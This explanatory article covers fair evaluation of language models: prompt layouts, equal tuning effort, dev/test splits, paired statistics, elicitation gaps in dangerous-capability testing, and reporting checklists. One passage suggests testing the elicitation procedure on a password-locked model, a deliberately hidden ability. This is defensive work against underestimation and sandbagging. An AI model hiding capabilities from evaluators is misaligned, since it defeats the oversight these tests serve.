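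Some individual effects are much larger than the averages. On GPQA, Llama 3.3 70B scored 40.4% with HELM's prompt and 55.8% with the same instruction in DSPy's layout. Aali and colleagues took some of the HELM scores from its public leaderboard, so part of the gap could come from details of the original runs. The gap is still a good reason to try more than one layout before concluding that a model is bad at science.

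The best of five prompts may not be the best possible one. When Aali and colleagues also tried GEPA on MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 73.2%, higher than all five of its earlier results. They recommend that leaderboards publish scores under several prompts. They warn that without a common set of prompts or a published search budget, developers would have an incentive to keep optimising prompts to climb the leaderboard.

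### Equal effort for each model

A comparison of models with tuned prompts is fair only if the tester puts similar effort into tuning each model's prompt, though the resulting prompts can be very different. Similar effort could mean the same number of candidate prompts, the same tuning tasks and the same hours of a person's time.

Comparing two models' scores can mislead when only one model's prompt has been optimised. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, optimising the prompt with MIPROv2 raised the score of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, from 65.4% to 78.8%. That is close to the 81.7% listed for GPT-4o on HELM's public leaderboard, but nobody had optimised GPT-4o's prompt in the same way, and its score might have risen too.

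Professional testers have the same problem. METR (2024) acknowledged that it developed its methods mainly on GPT-4 before transferring them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may have made the gap between the two models look larger than it was. According to Starace, in its later work on time horizons METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did less for the others.

### Tuning and testing on different tasks

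A tester who rewrites a prompt after each failure is fitting it to the tasks used, so the final score has to come from other tasks. In its guidelines for testing dangerous abilities, METR (2024) calls the tasks used for rewriting the dev set and the tasks used for the final score the test set. The tester runs the model on the dev set, reads the failures and fixes the most important causes, then repeats this until every major type of failure has been dealt with, or until the five largest have been and new ones keep appearing. A much higher score on the dev set than on the test set suggests that the prompt has become too specific to the dev set.

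The dev set also has to be large enough. On MMLU-Pro, Aali and colleagues gave the optimizers 35 questions to draw examples from and 35 more for choosing between prompts. With a true score near 65%, a result on 35 questions has a standard error of

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 35) = 0.081

or about 8 points, so an optimizer can easily choose a bad prompt. This may be why MIPROv2's prompt gave Llama 3.3 70B only 56.5% on the test questions, when HELM's plain prompt gave it 64.7%.

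METR allows some fixes on the test set too. It sorts failures into three types:

| Type of failure | Example | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off the instructions, or the agent waits for a confirmation that never comes | Fix it even on the test set |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the dev set, then leave it |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either of the above |

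The same distinction applies to facts in the prompt. If a model fails because it doesn't know today's date or how its tools work, METR counts the failure as spurious, because one short text could fix it for every task. If the model fails because it lacks a fact that only one task needs, METR counts the failure as real. The tester can therefore add general information at any stage but shouldn't add hints for particular test tasks. METR described its advice as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

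These rules favour higher scores by design, since underestimating a dangerous ability is the worse mistake. A tester who wants to know whether one configuration beats another has to look equally hard for spurious failures in both. When METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds, it looked for technical problems only in tasks where the two products did much worse, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers over stray spaces or line breaks. Correcting those scores could only help Claude Code and Codex, and they still showed no clear advantage, so the one-sided check doesn't undermine METR's conclusion.

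### Running every task with and without the text

To measure what a piece of text contributes, the tester runs every test task in both conditions and compares the results task by task. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks without a manual and 55 with it:

| | Passes with the manual | Fails with the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without it | 35 | 5 |
| Fails without it | 20 | 40 |

The manual gained 20 tasks and lost 5, so the difference is 15 points. Only these 25 tasks tell the tester anything about whether the manual helps. Score each task +1 if the model gained it, −1 if the model lost it and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.15, the average of the squares is 0.25, and the variance is 0.25 − 0.15² = 0.2275. The standard error of the difference is therefore

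√(0.2275 / 100) = √(25 − 225/100) / 100 = 0.048

or 4.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 6 to 24 points. The manual almost certainly helped on tasks like these, but the data don't show whether it helped a little or a lot.

If the tester had used 100 different tasks for each condition, the standard error would have been

√((0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 100) = 0.070

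and the interval would have run from about 1 to 29 points. Using the same tasks removes the noise that comes from one set being harder than the other.

The two pass rates alone aren't enough to calculate the paired interval. A manual that gained 40 tasks and lost 25 would also raise the score from 40 to 55, but the standard error would be 7.9 points and the interval would include zero. A report should give the numbers of tasks gained and lost as well as the two pass rates.

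McNemar's test is another way to check the result. If the manual made no difference, each of the 25 changed tasks would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5, in either direction, would be about 0.4%. Aali and colleagues used this test on their results, pooled over all models and benchmarks, and found that the reasoning prompt and both optimizers significantly improved on HELM's prompt. They also corrected for making several comparisons. Without such a correction, a tester who tries twenty useless prompts should expect about one to pass a 5% test by luck.

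Detecting a small effect takes many more tasks. If a prompt changes the result on a quarter of tasks but has a true net gain of 3 percentage points, the tester needs about 2,200 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance threshold. Many prompt comparisons that use a few dozen tasks can't show whether a small improvement is real.

When a model samples its answers at random, the results on some tasks will change between runs even if the prompt stays the same. The tester can see how many change by running the condition without the manual twice. The tester can also run each task several times in both conditions and compare its pass rates. More runs reduce the sampling noise, but running 100 tasks five times each is less informative than running 500 different tasks once, because repeated runs of a task share its peculiarities.

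Starace accounted for this in the GAIA study with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the results at random. For each model, the software drew a new list of questions 5,000 times, with repeats allowed. It included all three attempts at each question drawn and used the same list for every scaffold, so the comparison stayed paired.

The two conditions should also differ in only one element. To isolate the effect of written reasoning on MedCalc-Bench, Aali and colleagues kept the instructions and examples the same and varied only whether the prompt included a request for reasoning. Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% without the request and 21.7% with it.

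If two elements might affect each other, as reasoning effort and the harness did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the tester needs to run all four combinations.

### How much better could the score be?

A careful comparison of two configurations doesn't show how well the model would do in a third. A tester who makes a claim about what the model could do at all also has to estimate the remaining elicitation gap.

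A team can estimate how much more prompt tuning would help by plotting the score against effort. Suppose its best prompt scores 40% after one day of work, 48% after two days, 52% after four and 54% after eight. Each doubling of the time has added half as much as the one before. If that continued, further work would add 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or about 2 points in all, and the score would level off near 56%. The scores should come from tasks the team didn't tune on, or the curve may keep rising because of overfitting.

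METR plotted scores against tokens for its comparison of coding agents. It counted a run as a failure at every token count before the run finished. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off at the limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with a limit of 32 million, which barely changed the result.

A flat curve shows only that more of the kind of effort on its horizontal axis doesn't help, so a different change still might. For example, more tokens won't help an agent whose harness discards its reasoning, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Similarly, extrapolating from the team's eight days of prompt writing assumes that nobody will later think of a better tool.

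In 2024, METR ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks to estimate how much extra effort can improve results. With the same simple scaffold, OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from about 5% to 30%, though METR had spent only a day or two on the base model's few-shot prompt. METR then added better prompts and tools, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step for a second model to choose from. The rate rose to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

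METR's 2026 comparison also found no large gain, this time in time horizon, which measures how long a task an agent can complete. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples. GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe, METR's more elaborate scaffold, in only 14.5% of samples. METR concluded that the choice of scaffold makes no huge difference for these models, but thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 it didn't test, might be much better at using Codex.

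The gap between scaffolds for Opus 4.7 on GAIA was larger, at 28 points. The starting point probably explains part of the difference. METR's scaffolds were already good for its tasks, while the ReAct setup on GAIA was an untuned default that lacked some of the other scaffolds' tools. The gain from more elicitation depends on how much the tester has already done, so METR's 8 points can't be used as a general allowance for other tests.

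### Outside attempts and fine-tuning

Another team may find what the first one missed. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should declare that they don't expect another team to improve the score significantly, and the guidelines recommend that a second team then try. A failed attempt is stronger evidence for the declaration if the second team was skilled, had plenty of time and didn't copy the first team's approach. The guidelines also suggest running the whole procedure on a password-locked model, to see whether the procedure finds an ability the model is known to have.

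Testers can also use fine-tuning to check a prompt search. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, found that combining techniques improves elicitation, but concluded that fine-tuning should be the method of choice where possible. If training on a handful of examples raises the score well above the best prompt's, the search probably missed something. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the tester should report the fine-tuned score separately from the prompted one.

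Testers who don't work for a model's developer often can't elicit its abilities properly. For its 2024 study, METR could train the models only through OpenAI's public service, which offered one kind of fine-tuning, and it thought full access to the weights might have given much better results. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based its risk assessment partly on OpenAI's statements about how the company had elicited the model's abilities. An outside report should make clear which claims rest on the testers' own runs and which on the developer's statements.

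Some gap may remain even after these checks, so METR's example protocol adds a safety margin to the measured score. The margin allows for improvements that a developer makes before the next test or that someone makes with stolen weights. Its size can determine whether a model crosses a risk threshold, so it needs supporting evidence just as the score does.

The AI Security Institute has turned similar advice into a checklist for its own researchers. It covers the choice of baseline, a pilot study, leaks between tuning and test data, serious failures to detect and fix, and the prompting techniques to try before accepting a low score. Researchers also share negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. The Institute estimates that elicitation could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. It also sees elicitation experiments as a way to forecast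 capabilities with few resources, because what takes an expert a month of work with today's model may be easy with a later one.

### What published papers leave out

Readers can use little of this if a paper doesn't describe its configuration. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They used a language model to extract details from the abstracts, and from the full text of the roughly one quarter of papers for which they could get it.

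Among papers on models that can reason, 2.2% of abstracts (23 of 1,044) and 21.2% of full texts (111 of 524) stated whether reasoning was on. The second figure is the more worrying one, since abstracts are short and the methods section is the natural place for such details. Other settings in the full texts varied widely:

| What the full text states | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
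| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the tests | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

Each percentage covers only the papers to which the setting applied. Some authors who didn't mention tools probably used none, but readers can't tell which ones, particularly when a product searches the web by default. The share of papers that reported every setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

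The audit also has weaknesses. Two people checked a sample of abstracts and agreed on the main model in only 72% of the papers that both included. The audit uses the main model to determine whether a paper counts as one about reasoning. It also cites METR's 2024 study as showing that elicitation makes much more difference than the model version, but METR's figures don't support that. The large gain in that study came from OpenAI's training, which changed the weights, and it was only about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

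A missing test date can matter as much as a missing setting. Gringras and Salahshoor also used Epoch AI's index of general capability to measure how far the tested models were behind the best available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points when they assumed that undated tests took place 180 days before publication. Among papers that gave a date, it was 3.52 points. Those papers may have used better models, but checking this would require dates for the rest.

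### A checklist and a model sentence

To improve reporting, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist called VERSIO-AI, with 13 items in four groups:

| Group | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| The model | 1. exact version; 2. provider and means of access; 3. dates of the tests |
| The comparison | 4. the model's tier within its family and why the authors chose it; 5. whether the claim concerns the best models available, those in ordinary use or one tier; 6. any person or system used for comparison |
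| The configuration | 7. whether reasoning was on; 8. reasoning effort; 9. tools and retrieval; 10. scaffold; 11. prompting strategy |
| The result | 12. sampling settings and number of runs; 13. whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

They want journals to reject without review any paper that omits item 1, 5 or 7. Their separate specification lists items 1 and 3 instead, and they haven't yet reconciled the two.

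An author might satisfy item 11 with a label such as "few-shot", which isn't enough to repeat a test when a change of layout can move a score by 15 points. Publishing the full text of every prompt, including the system prompt and any files the agent loaded, is safer. The checklist's headings also omit the limit on output tokens and the rule for counting a success, both of which can change the score. A paper on prompts should also report how many versions the authors tried and on which tasks.

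A full report of the example with the manual could fit into one long sentence. The model and its settings are invented:

> Model X (version x-2026-08-14) passed 55 of 100 test tasks with a 9,000-token manual in its system prompt and 40 without it, a gain of 15 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 24). It passed 20 tasks only with the manual and 5 only without it, with one attempt per task in each condition. We had chosen the prompt from eight versions using 50 other tasks. We ran the test between 7 and 9 September 2026 through the developer's API in our own harness, with high reasoning effort, temperature 1, a limit of 60,000 output tokens, a command line and no web access.

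An abstract has less room, but it can still name the model and the most important settings: "With high reasoning effort, Model X passed 55% of tasks with the manual in its prompt and 40% without it."
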